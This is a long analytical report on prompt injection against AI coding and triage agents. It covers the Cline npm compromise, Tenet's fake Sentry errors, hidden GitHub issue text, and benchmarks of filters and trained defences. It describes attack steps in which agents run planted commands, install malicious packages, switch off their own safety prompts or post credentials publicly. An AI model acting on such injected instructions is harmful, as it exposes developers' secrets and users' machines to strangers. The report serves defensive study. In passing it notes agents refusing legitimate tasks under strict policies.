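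Separate credentials for nightly releases would have limited the damage from the theft but not prevented it. People who install nightly versions would still have been exposed, and the maintainers would have had to run a second publisher account and a second npm package. This is probably the most work of the three changes.

None of these measures cancels a token that has already been stolen. The best remedy is to have no long-lived token. npm supports trusted publishing, in which a release workflow proves its identity and receives a credential that soon expires. Cline had set this up before the incident, but Plate infers from the package's metadata that it had also left the older kind of token enabled. The thief could therefore bypass trusted publishing.

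Likhith notes that the unauthorised release, version 2.3.0, came from an ordinary user account and lacked the signed record of origin that earlier releases carried. StepSecurity's monitor flagged it 14 minutes after publication, but Cline took more than seven hours after that to publish a clean version. Cline now publishes to npm only through trusted publishing.

Trusted publishing would have made the old token useless, but it would not protect a release job that has already loaded altered packages, because the attacker's code could publish with the job's own identity. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* describes another shared-cache compromise that began with a pull request. In that case, the signed record was accurate about where the package came from, but the attacker had already tampered with the build.

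In *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (2026), GitHub, which runs npm, describes an opt-in setting introduced in May 2026 that holds a new release at the registry until a person approves it with a second authentication factor. Because the registry enforces this approval, unlike Cline's, a stolen publishing token is not enough to bypass it. GitHub also announced that npm version 12 would stop running installation scripts by default, which should prevent a line like the one in Cline's version 2.3.0 from installing anything without the user's consent.

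### Scheduled agents and GitHub's cache rule

On 26 June 2026 GitHub restricted the shared cache. A workflow that outsiders can trigger and that runs on the default branch can still read that branch's cache but can no longer write to it. Cline's triage job met both conditions, so under the new rule an attacker could not have used it to plant altered packages for the nightly job.

The rule depends on what starts a workflow, not on the text an agent reads once it is running. A scheduled workflow keeps full access to the cache because an outsider can't trigger it. But an agent that a team runs every night to work through the day's bug reports would read strangers' text just as Cline's did. If it could run commands, a hostile report might still lead to altered files in a cache that a release job uses. trackr.live also describes a remaining risk where outside input can reach a trusted workflow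 that writes to the cache.

Maintainers can remove this access themselves with GitHub's cache-mode setting, which limits what a single workflow or job may do with the cache. An agent that only sorts issues does not need to write to the cache, even if it runs on a schedule. For jobs that restore cached files, GitHub recommends in its caching documentation that those files be treated as untrusted input.

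## Fake error reports in Sentry and agents that ignored a warning

A stranger needed a GitHub account to reach Cline's triage agent, but some error queues don't require even that. In June 2026 the security company Tenet Security showed that an outsider could send a false error to Sentry, the error-collection service, and get a developer's coding agent to run a command. Tenet calls the attack agentjacking and found that it worked even on agents told to ignore untrusted data.

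### A public key for reporting errors

If the Save button fails in a customer's browser, the site's developers may never find out. Sentry gives them a program to include in the site that sends a report when something breaks. The site's code contains the address for these reports, called a Data Source Name (DSN), which combines the address of Sentry's server with a project number and a public key. Anyone who visits the site can find the DSN and use it to send their own reports.

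Sentry intended this. Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* describes the address as safe to publish because it lets people submit events but not read anything. Sentry accepts that anyone could send events "with any information they want", but considers this rare and lets customers block senders or replace the key. A Sentry help page adds that a visible key is "not considered a security vulnerability", since an outsider can't use it to read, change or delete data.

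Putting the key in the site's public code was reasonable when only people read the errors, because a false one wasted a few minutes of a developer's time. A coding agent that reads the same queue may be able to run commands, so anyone who can write to the queue may be able to influence the agent. Replacing the key does little to protect against this, since the new key has to go into the public code too.

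Other error queues have the same weakness. TechSpective (2026) names Cloudflare and Datadog as services that also use public write keys. A private feedback tool such as Loopback has the same problem if the developer connects it to Sentry.

### From a false error to a command

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes the attack, which runs as follows.

1. The attacker copies the DSN from the target's website.
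2. The attacker sends Sentry a false error. It contains a made-up "Resolution" section, laid out like Sentry's own guidance, which recommends running a command.
3. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues.
4. The agent fetches the errors through Sentry's connector, a program that lets agents query Sentry over the Model Context Protocol. The false error arrives as a tool result.
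5. The agent runs the recommended command on the developer's machine, with the developer's privileges.

As in the Cline case, the command downloaded and ran a package from npm. Tenet's package was harmless, but *Agentjacking* (Vaughan, 2026) says it checked for cloud credentials, access tokens and other secrets that a real attacker might steal. The attacker never has to contact the developer or break into Sentry.

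Sentry's connector only retrieved the error, and the agent ran the command with a separate tool. The danger came from giving one agent both tools, so someone who reviewed the connector by itself would have found nothing that could run the attacker's code.

The developer's request in step 3 isn't always necessary. If a trigger, like AgentsRoom's, puts the text of a Sentry alert in the prompt, a fake error could both start the agent and supply its instructions.

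### What Tenet's numbers count

Tenet reports 2,388 exposed organisations. According to Hyrax's *Agentjacking* (2026), Tenet found them by passive searching, and 71 rank among the million most popular websites. "Exposed" means an organisation had a public key that a stranger could use to send events to its error queue. It doesn't mean the organisation used a coding agent, connected it to Sentry or let it run commands. Sentry designed these keys to be public, so the figure mainly counts Sentry customers that Tenet found.

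Hackread's *Agentjacking* provides stronger evidence. It reports that agents at more than 100 organisations acted on a false error and ran Tenet's test package, including one at a technology company valued at about $250 billion. Tenet calls the testing controlled, but the organisations were real, so the result shows that developers give agents enough access for the attack to work, which a laboratory test could not show. It is unclear from the press accounts whether any of those developers approved the command before it ran.

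The 85% success rate is harder to interpret because its denominator is unclear. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Tenet tested the attack against over 100 organisations and succeeded 85% of the time "against injected errors". But Tenet's own figure of 100-plus counts agents that acted, so it can't also be the total tested. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, applies the 85% to a group of popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, applies it to Claude Code alone. None of the three sources gives the number of attempts or a separate rate for each agent.

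It is also unclear how Tenet counted false errors that no agent opened. If Tenet counted them as failures, developers at nearly every target must have asked an agent to look at Sentry during the test, which seems unlikely. The rate probably covers only cases where an agent read the false error. If so, the attack usually worked once an agent saw it, but the 85% is not an exposed organisation's chance of falling victim.

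Tenet has a commercial interest in these results because it sells security for AI agents. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the company's launch on 17 June, eight days after Tenet published the research. In its post, Tenet calls the attack "invisible to every security control" and concludes that it can now be caught only in the agent while it runs. The first claim is too strong, since a sandbox without network access would have stopped the package from downloading. The demonstration is still credible, and Sentry acknowledged the problem. According to CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack*, it is unclear whether anyone has used the method in a real attack.

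### The warning to ignore untrusted data

Tenet tried telling the agents to ignore untrusted data, but Callahan quotes its conclusion that they ran the command despite explicit instructions given "through detailed system prompts and skills". A system prompt contains standing instructions that come before the user's request, and a skill is a set of instructions for a particular kind of work.

The press accounts don't reproduce the warnings, identify which agents received them or compare success rates with and without them. CPO Magazine's claim that the agents would "always" run the command is hard to reconcile with an overall success rate of 85%. A warning that halved the success rate would still be consistent with Tenet's statement. The finding is good evidence that developers can't rely on a warning alone, but it doesn't show how much a warning helps.

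Tenet's Barak Sternberg told TechSpective that he thinks the warnings failed because the agents treated the recommended fix as the result of their own investigation. In his account, an agent that sees what looks like a real problem starts reasoning towards a solution, and the warning about outside data never seems relevant. This is plausible, but counting how often the attack worked is not enough to test it, because it is a claim about the model's reasoning.

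The warning may also have been hard to apply. The developer had asked the agent to use the error reports, so it couldn't ignore them, and the false resolution looked like advice from Sentry, a service the developer had chosen to connect. An agent that knew to distrust strangers could still fail to recognise that one had written this text. A rule against running any command that appears in an error report would avoid that mistake, because the agent wouldn't have to work out who wrote the command.

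Tenet has released agent-jackstop, a free set of settings for Claude Code and Cursor. According to Callahan, the settings treat content from connectors as untrusted and require a person's approval before the agent runs commands that came from external tools. Given Tenet's results, the approval requirement is probably more important, but it still depends on a developer noticing that a plausible diagnostic command is hostile.

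### Sentry's refusal and its filter

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. According to Tenet, Sentry acknowledged it the same day but declined to fix the root cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Hyrax adds that Sentry pointed to the model companies' middleware, which is software that checks what passes between a model and its tools.

Sentry's reason is sound when applied to receiving errors. An anonymous visitor's browser can't prove that a crash happened, because whoever controls the browser can change what it reports. Sentry also can't reject every report that contains code or commands, since genuine errors often include them and developers need the details.

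The argument is weaker for the connector, which Sentry also supplies and which determines how an error appears to the agent. Tenet found that the false resolution looked the same to an agent as Sentry's own guidance. Sentry could put its own advice in one labelled field and the submitted text in another, and remove the formatting that made the two look alike. A model might still follow the submitted text, but it would no longer appear to come from Sentry.

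Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, can also make a false fix seem more authoritative. SecurityWeek reports that in Tenet's follow-up research, Seer adopted a false fix as its own, and a coding agent that trusted Seer then ran the attacker's code.

Sentry added a filter for all its customers, but it blocks only one string, which Hackread identifies as the validation text from Tenet's demonstration. The filter can stop exact copies of the demonstration, and a similar filter could help during an attack that sends identical text to many projects. But Sentry's filter does nothing against an attacker who writes a different error. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* fairly describes it as treating the symptom.

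### Who could fix what

Tenet's post attributes the fault both to a flaw in how Sentry's intake and connector work together and to a limitation of the models. Both descriptions are accurate. Sentry and the model developers each control a different part of the chain.

| Party | What it could do | What it could not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Error service (Sentry) | Limit or block senders who abuse a public key | A single well-made false error |
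| Connector (also from Sentry) | Separate Sentry's advice from submitted text | A model following the submitted text anyway |
| Agent's maker | Train the model to resist, block network access by default, ask before running new packages | A user switching these protections off |
| User and employer | Choose the connectors, restrict commands, keep valuable secrets off the machine | Strangers writing to the error queue |

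Sternberg compares the situation to the early years of cloud computing, before providers and customers had settled who was responsible for which parts of security. He points out that Anthropic doesn't know enough about each company's business to secure every session, while Sentry can't see what an agent does with an error. Telling a legitimate package from a malicious one may require knowing what a company normally installs.

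This is a good reason for users to set some of the limits themselves, but the agent's maker chooses the defaults. Vaughan explains that Codex's default sandbox blocks network access while commands run. Tenet nevertheless lists Codex among the agents it hijacked, and CPO Magazine reports that sandboxing didn't stop agents from acting on the false errors. Those users may have allowed network access or approved the command, but neither Tenet nor CPO Magazine describes the settings.

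Such settings are easy to get wrong. Vaughan's sample configuration blocks most of the internet but makes an exception for npm, the registry that Tenet's package came from. He also offers a script meant to find suspicious commands in Sentry errors, but it runs before the agent calls Sentry's connector, so it examines the agent's query rather than the error Sentry returns. A check on the command itself, just before the agent runs it, would be in the right place.

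Vaughan passes on a recommendation from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, to send browser errors through the site's own server. This hides the DSN and lets the site's developers filter reports, but their server still has to accept errors from anonymous visitors.

Hyrax, which sells automated code review, argues that the most durable check comes before a developer merges the agent's changes. A check at that point could catch a harmful line the agent wrote into the project, but it would be too late in Tenet's demonstration, where the attacker's package runs on the developer's machine before there is any change to review.

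### How the user's request changes the risk

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the user's choice of task and wording also affects an agent's vulnerability. They planted harmful code in files from 20 real software projects, either directly or through a second file. They then gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, one of four tasks: set up the project, run its tests, fix a bug or add a feature.

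The researchers worded each task in four ways. One was a plain request, and the other three were based on prompts people had posted on social media, with one chatty and vague, one very short, and one full of typos. They also varied the standing instructions, giving the agent either no extra instructions, ordinary skills, or the same skills plus security rules. The combinations gave 1,920 runs. An attack counted as successful if a test server received the file that the planted code was meant to steal.

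The agent's task made the biggest difference to the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. The rate was 45.5% for running tests, 24.9% for setting up the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug. Agents warned the user in 34.9% of runs when setting up a project, but in only 9.4% when running tests. In one matched example, the agent inspected a setup file and spotted the planted code, but treated a test file as something to execute.

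Wording had a smaller effect.

| Wording | Attack succeeded | Task completed | Completed without a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 25.8% | 62.3% | 42.5% |
| Chatty and vague | 21.1% | 58.0% | 41.5% |
| Very short | 20.5% | 54.7% | 40.5% |
| Full of typing errors | 26.5% | 61.4% | 41.8% |

Only the very short wording differed significantly from the plain one after the researchers accounted for the task and standing instructions. With short requests, the agent seems to have avoided some attacks by doing less work. In the case study, it made 52 tool calls and ran six test commands with a plain request, while with a short one it made 37 calls, ran two test commands and never reached the harmful code. This supports the opposite of what the researchers suggest at one point, that short requests make the agent explore more thoroughly and discover the planted code. Short requests also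 produced slightly fewer warnings, and the share of runs that were both useful and safe didn't improve.

The study also compares runs with and without security rules, a comparison missing from the accounts of Tenet's warnings. Adding the rules to the ordinary skills raised the share of runs in which the agent warned the user from 10.1% to 14.8%. Attack success fell only from 25.5% to 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues explain that the warning often came too late to stop the harmful code.

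None of this directly measures the danger of an order such as "work the queue". The attacks were in project files, the bug reports were genuine, and the agents could act without human approval. The low rate for bug fixing therefore doesn't mean that hostile bug reports rarely work. The planted code was in a test file, and an agent could fix a bug without running that file. In Tenet's demonstration, the hostile text was in the error the developer had asked the agent to resolve.

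The study gives no reason to think "work the queue" is safe just because it is short. Short requests seemed to help when the agent stopped early, but an agent told to clear a queue is supposed to continue until every item is done. The request also doesn't specify a fault or a method, so the agent has to get both from the feedback items.

A long queue also gives an attacker more attempts. If each hostile item had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, ten items would give the attacker about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts with similar text are unlikely to be independent, but even a low success rate per item is a concern when strangers can submit as many items as they like.

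A developer could instead ask the agent to find the cause of one named error in the project's own code and propose a change without installing anything. The error would still influence where the agent looks, but a recommendation to run a new package would clearly fall outside the request. The developer can also block new packages in the agent's permission settings, which holds even if the error misleads the model.

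## Tests of filters, warnings and trained resistance

A rule against new packages limits what a misled agent can do. Companies and researchers have also tried to stop strangers' text from misleading the agent. Some defences mark the text or train the model to give it less weight. Others add a filter, a program or model that tries to recognise and block malicious text. Many of these defences did well in their makers' own tests but badly once someone set out to break them.

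### How the defences work

Suppose the customer's complaint about the Save button ends with an order to the agent. The simplest defence is to mark the complaint as outside text. The software puts delimiters around it or encodes it to look different from the rest of the context, and the standing instructions include a rule against obeying anything marked this way. Spotlighting works like this. Prompt sandwiching instead repeats the developer's request after the complaint to remind the model of it. The model may still ignore the markers or the reminder.

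Developers can also train a model to keep instructions and data apart. They generate examples in which a document or tool result contains an order, and adjust the model until it ignores the order and continues the user's task. StruQ and MetaSecAlign are two research methods for this training. This kind of training is how a written ranking of instructions, such as the one in OpenAI's Model Spec, comes to affect what a model does.

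Classifiers work without changing the agent's model. Most are small language models trained on a mix of harmless text and known attacks. A classifier gives each item a score, and the software blocks any item that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest reports.

Some filters check behaviour as well as wording. DataSentinel gives a model a small dummy task along with the suspect text and checks whether the model still completes it. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent proposes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from the outside text rather than the user. Comparing runs suits a review queue better than searching for instructions, but it could miss the suggestion to remove the password rule, which an agent might follow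 only because the developer had asked for a fix.

### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Some of the researchers work for companies that depend on such defences, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Their attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker changed the text in response to the defence. A program proposed a text, ran it against the defended system, scored the result and used the best attempts to write new ones. In one version, a language model rewrote the promising texts. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model itself with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for texts that worked. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see the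 agent's reasoning and tool calls after each attempt.

Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks with tools such as messaging and calendars. AgentDojo's ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's makers had reported a 2% attack success rate. The adaptive attacks succeeded far more often.

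| Defence | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Dummy task | Every case tested |
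| MELON | Compares two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed between them. PIGuard's 71% could reflect a better classifier, but people in the competition also got past every classifier. On a selected set of cases that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

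Many of the texts that got past the classifiers looked like ordinary office notes. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a classifier couldn't flag them without also flagging harmless messages much more often. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem either.

The researchers' attackers had advantages that a stranger with a bug report might lack. The automated search received the classifier's score after every attempt, and the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. A customer who writes to a private feedback board sees no score and may never learn what the agent did. An attacker on a public project can copy the repository, as Khan did with Cline's, and practise against the same agent with their own account. Some classifiers are also free to download. Attack success rates above 90% are therefore a reasonable warning for a public issue tracker but probably too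 pessimistic for a closed board.

### Why a fixed test set overstates a defence

A fixed test set is a list of attack texts collected earlier, often because they had worked on older models. The makers of a defence can study the list or train on similar examples. But an attacker writes new texts after the defence exists and discards attempts that fail.

Filters can do much better on a list of known attacks than against a new one. Sentry's one-string filter is an extreme case, because it would get a perfect score on a test set made of copies of Tenet's demonstration. Classifiers generalise better, but they can have the same problem.

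The two kinds of test also measure different quantities. If a defence stops 99 of the 100 texts on a list, the attack success rate is 1%. But an attacker can send the remaining text every time, and the defence may hardly work against it. A low average over old attacks is weak evidence of how well the defence would resist the best attack someone could find, which is why the measured rate can rise from 1% to 95% without any change in the defence.

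For the same reason, a test in which every attack fails can't prove a defence is sound. Nasr and colleagues say evaluators can at most try hard to break a defence and fail. They recommend that companies give human testers full details of the defences.

A test set can also put the malicious text in only one place. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a simple research agent identical malicious text in three places: a debugging file, a log, and an error message returned by a service the agent had just called. The agent running GPT-5.4-mini did what the attacker wanted in 8.9% of attempts with the file, 35.6% with the log and 93.3% with the error message. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%. A developer who tested only the file would have thought both models were fairly safe.

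A feedback item is closer to the file or the log, because someone wrote it before the agent started. But an agent that tries to reproduce a bug will run the program and read its output. If a stranger controls part of that output, the higher rates may apply. In the main experiments of Fu and colleagues, the attacker controlled a working part of the system, such as a backend service. Few people who file bug reports have that much access.

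The same study tested warnings in the agent's instructions. General security warnings left the attack success rate high, which fits the earlier evidence that Tenet's agents ignored a warning about untrusted data and that the security rules in Zhu and colleagues' experiment made little difference. Explicit policies that restricted particular operations cut the rate substantially, but the agents then refused many legitimate tasks too. Such a policy loses much of its benefit if the agent has to refuse ordinary repairs.

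### Malicious issues and coding agents

Results from office tasks only partly predict how a coding agent will behave, because a coding agent has a command line and may expect reports to include commands for it to run. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested malicious GitHub issues on Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop. According to Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, the researchers turned six genuine issues from two Python projects into 696 malicious variants and ran each on six combinations of agent and model. The agent carried out the unsafe action in 2,776 of 4,176 runs (66.5%).

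The rate depended heavily on the action. *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (2026), an article about using Codex safely, gives the breakdown.

| Unsafe action | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Install a malicious package | 96.6% |
| Change the agent's settings to turn off safety prompts | 84.7% |
| Create hidden scripts that run later | 59.8% |
| Start thousands of processes | 24.9% |

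The agents seem to have based their refusals more on whether an action looked dangerous than on whether anyone had authorised it. Installing a package is routine in software work, while running thousands of processes looks like a fault or an attack. Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Codex and Claude Code. Both resisted several attacks that spelled out a sensitive command, but resisted much less when the researchers described the same action as a diagnostic step. Overall, the attacks succeeded in 61.3% of attempts on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code.

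In *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface*, Singh and colleagues found that nearly all refusals came from the models and that the agent software added little. The refusal rate was 84.8% for Codex Desktop with GPT-5.3 Codex, 73.6% for Codex Desktop with GPT-5.4, and 41.1% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. They also found that boundary markers similar to Spotlighting gave negligible extra protection. Changes to the layout and language of the malicious text made little difference either, so a filter that looks for odd formatting would have been of little use.

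Promptfoo points out that the benchmark's 696 cases are variants of six issues and so aren't independent, that all runs used one developer prompt, and that the results don't rank the vendors. The benchmark also left out the command-line version of Codex. That version blocks network access by default, which should stop most attempts to download a malicious package, the most successful of the four attacks.

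Other tests of coding agents found much lower attack success rates. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), ordinary injection attacks succeeded 23.3% of the time against Codex with GPT-5.4, compared with 73.6% for the same model in IssueTrojanBench. The rate for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 was lower still, at 16.7%, but it scored 36.7% on the same benchmark's measure of useful work, while Codex scored 70.0%. Some of Claude Code's apparent resistance may come from doing less work, as with the very short requests in Zhu and colleagues' study.

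*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, found no run in which an agent followed an instruction planted in a code comment, a project's introductory file or a status response. In one run, Codex did add a planted package to the project. So recent agents can resist simple planted instructions. The figures range from almost zero to 73.6% mostly because the attacks, tasks and agent settings differ, so a developer can't pick one of them as the risk to their own queue.

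### Rates in the companies' own tests

AI companies publish prompt injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These results depend heavily on the type of task and how many attempts the attacker is allowed.

| Model | Task | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
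| Claude Mythos Preview | Operating a computer | 1 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Several kinds of outside content | Share of all attempts | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | Not specified | 2.87% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 card. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of a later Anthropic card, gives the result for Mythos Preview. The coding figures are from Anthropic's June 2026 card, as reported by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), which describes the attacks as adaptive. In the card itself, Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, achieved the best result so far on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan.

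OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, a model trained to find successful attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranked instructions, worked only about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, which arrive through a tool, are the kind that matters for a review queue. OpenAI's 3.77% rate for these is an average over several test environments, so it isn't a rate for coding. The GPT-6 Sol figure is calculated from the resistance rate in Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

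Both companies have since released newer models, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The older figures still illustrate how to interpret this kind of rate.

To illustrate the effect of repeated tries with invented numbers, suppose each malicious item has a 1% chance of success and a stranger submits 200 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If training cuts the rate per item to 0.1%, that chance falls to about 18%.

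Real attempts aren't independent. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula would make success practically certain long before the 200th try, but Anthropic measured 78.6%. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed every time in others. The formula overstates the attacker's chance when scenarios vary like this, although an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than one making independent attempts.

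Developers who compare models also need to check whether a percentage counts scenarios or single attempts. Fable 5's 0.41% is an excellent result if it is the share of scenarios that an attacker broke at least once in 200 attempts. If it is the share of single attempts that succeeded, the formula gives an attacker about a 56% chance of at least one success in 200 tries.

### What lower rates are worth

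These falling rates are good evidence that training helps. On computer tasks, an attacker's success rate on a single attempt fell from 17.8% for Opus 4.6 to 0.43% for Mythos Preview. On coding, Fable 5's rate was a fifth of Opus 4.8's. If each try has the same chance of success, an attacker needs about six tries on average at 17.8% and more than 230 at 0.43%. Few maintainers would overlook 230 strange issues from one account, and a limit on submissions could stop the attacker sooner.

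Nasr and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because the researchers tested whether an attacker could break each defence and did not try to measure the effort required. A defence that took an attacker a week to break would still count as broken in their study. For many small projects, a week's work could be enough to make the attacker choose another target. The researchers also say classifiers have practical value against unsophisticated attacks.

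It is less clear how long the extra cost to attackers will last. GPT-Red and the automated search in Nasr and colleagues' study both use AI to write the attacks, and such tools will probably get cheaper. An attacker can also make the 230 failed attempts on a private copy, so that the maintainers see only the one that works. A text that works on a popular agent may then work on many projects that use that agent.

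OpenAI doesn't expect training to eliminate prompt injection, which it says is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams on the web (Fortune, 2025). That comparison is sensible for a company that can accept some losses, but a project whose agent can reach its release credentials can tolerate fewer successful attacks, since one may be enough to compromise every user.

### Hidden text on GitHub and the cost of false alarms

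A filter also has to avoid blocking honest text in the queue. GitHub hides some text from human readers that an agent still receives in full. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) found that when this hidden text addresses an AI, it usually isn't an attack. A team that blocked it as strong evidence of an attack would mostly block honest text.

The two researchers, at the security company Radware, examined about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. Most came from a collection of all public issues and pull requests created between June and September 2026. After the researchers removed common software markers, about 4.9 million items still contained hidden text. Two language models and a check against project templates narrowed these to 5,251 items. People reviewed each one and confirmed 2,281 cases of hidden text addressed to an AI.

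| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Projects directing their own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Steering what an agent writes, such as its language or tone | 374 | 16% |
| Restricting agents, making them identify themselves or trapping them | 345 | 15% |
| Attacks on someone else's agent | 43 | 2% |

The largest group is notes that projects leave for their own agents. One agent might record that it has claimed an issue so that the others skip it. This use grew fivefold in four months. A filter that removed every hidden instruction would disrupt these projects far more often than it would stop an attack.

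The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million items. That count covers only hidden text, so it would have missed the visible issue title aimed at Cline's agent. The count also excludes harmless security tests that were labeled as such. The true number of injection attempts on GitHub is therefore higher, though probably still tiny compared with the number of ordinary issues.

Searching for suspicious phrases worked badly. Nakibly and Babo searched one month of GitHub text for 3,721 of them. After they set aside the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 candidates remained, and 116 were false alarms. Of the false alarms, 53 were ordinary English that happened to match, and 29 came from people reporting or discussing security flaws. A security project that used such a filter might block the reports it most needs.

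Language models found candidates better than keywords did, but their labels were unreliable too. Of the 1,019 items that the second model labelled as attacks, human review confirmed only 32. Another 101 were messages from projects to their own agents, written in a commanding tone that resembled an attack. The model also gave 11 real attacks a milder label.

The researchers gave these models little besides an item's title and its hidden text, and told the first one to flag anything doubtful. A commercial filter with more information might make fewer mistakes. But a simple calculation shows that any filter has trouble when attacks are this rare.

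When attacks are rare, even an accurate filter can raise mostly false alarms, as an example with invented numbers shows. A queue receives 10,000 items, of which 10 are malicious. A filter detects 99% of malicious items and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It will catch about 10 attacks and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alert in eleven is real. If one item in 3.3 million were an attack, the same filter would raise about 33,000 false alarms for each attack.

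The second figure would be too pessimistic for prominent projects, which attract more than their share of attacks. Of the 43 attacks, 19 targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Even so, a maintainer who sees ten false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss them all. The 99% is also optimistic, since an attacker who adapts to the filter could make it far lower. A filter that looks for instructions may also miss a report that contains only false facts.

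Today's attackers don't seem to adapt much. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, the attacks succeeded 19% of the time against one small, fast model. Removing the hidden text stopped all of them. A team might well choose a small model to save money on triage, so it is worth removing text that people can't see where no other agent depends on that text.

Where agents depend on hidden notes, the team could exempt the project's own markers from the filter, but the software would have to check which account posted each note. Anyone who can comment on a public issue can imitate a marker, and the researchers found 47 markers that recorded an approval or a skipped check. An exemption based on wording would therefore let forged approvals through.

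What a team does with the alerts matters as much as their accuracy. If the filter in the illustration deletes what it flags, about 100 customers never get an answer to their bug reports. If it holds flagged items for review, someone has to read about 110 items instead of 10,000, which is manageable. The other 9,890 or so may include attacks the filter missed, so the agent that reads them still needs limits on what it can do.

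## Hidden text in GitHub issues and what a human triage step can catch

Holding an item for review helps only if the reviewer can see what is wrong with it, and hidden text on GitHub can prevent that. In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan disclosed attacks on three agents that work on GitHub, including two attacks developed with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. Two of the agents started without anyone's approval. The third needed a maintainer to approve the issue first, but the maintainer could see only its harmless part.

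### Two agents that outsiders could start

Guan calls the method Comment and Control, a play on "command and control", the term for servers that attackers use to direct hacked machines. His attacks needed no such server because the instructions and the stolen data passed through GitHub.

The first target was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic workflow in which Claude checks pull requests for security flaws. Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) explains that the workflow put the pull request's title straight into the prompt and gave the agent unrestricted tools and access to the job's secrets. Guan submitted a pull request with instructions in the title to run commands and report the results. The agent complied, and the workflow posted its answer as a comment containing an Anthropic key and a GitHub access token.

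The second target was Google's Gemini CLI Action, which works on issues and includes each issue's title, description and comments in its prompt. The researchers used a title and a few comments to make the agent publish its own Gemini key in a public reply.

Opening the pull request or issue was enough to start the agent, so nobody at the target project had to do anything. By default, GitHub limits the first attack by withholding secrets from workflows that start from a fork (an outsider's own copy of a project). Guan notes that some projects override this default but doesn't estimate how many.

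In both cases the hostile text was in plain view, so a maintainer who read it before the agent started would have had a good chance of spotting it. Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review* relies on this kind of check. It warns that the workflow is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests, and it recommends a GitHub setting that makes workflows from outside contributors wait for a maintainer's approval. The advice is sound, but it makes the tool less useful, because strangers' pull requests most need a security review.

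### The part of an issue that the maintainer sees

GitHub Copilot's coding agent, now called Copilot cloud agent, already had a human triage step. Someone with write access to the project has to assign an issue to Copilot, which then works alone and opens a pull request. Guan filed an issue with a short visible request for some debugging and further instructions hidden from the page. Anyone who assigned it would have seen only the request. Copilot followed the hidden instructions too, and its pull request included a file containing four credentials. Three protections that GitHub had built into the environment where Copilot runs also failed to stop the theft.

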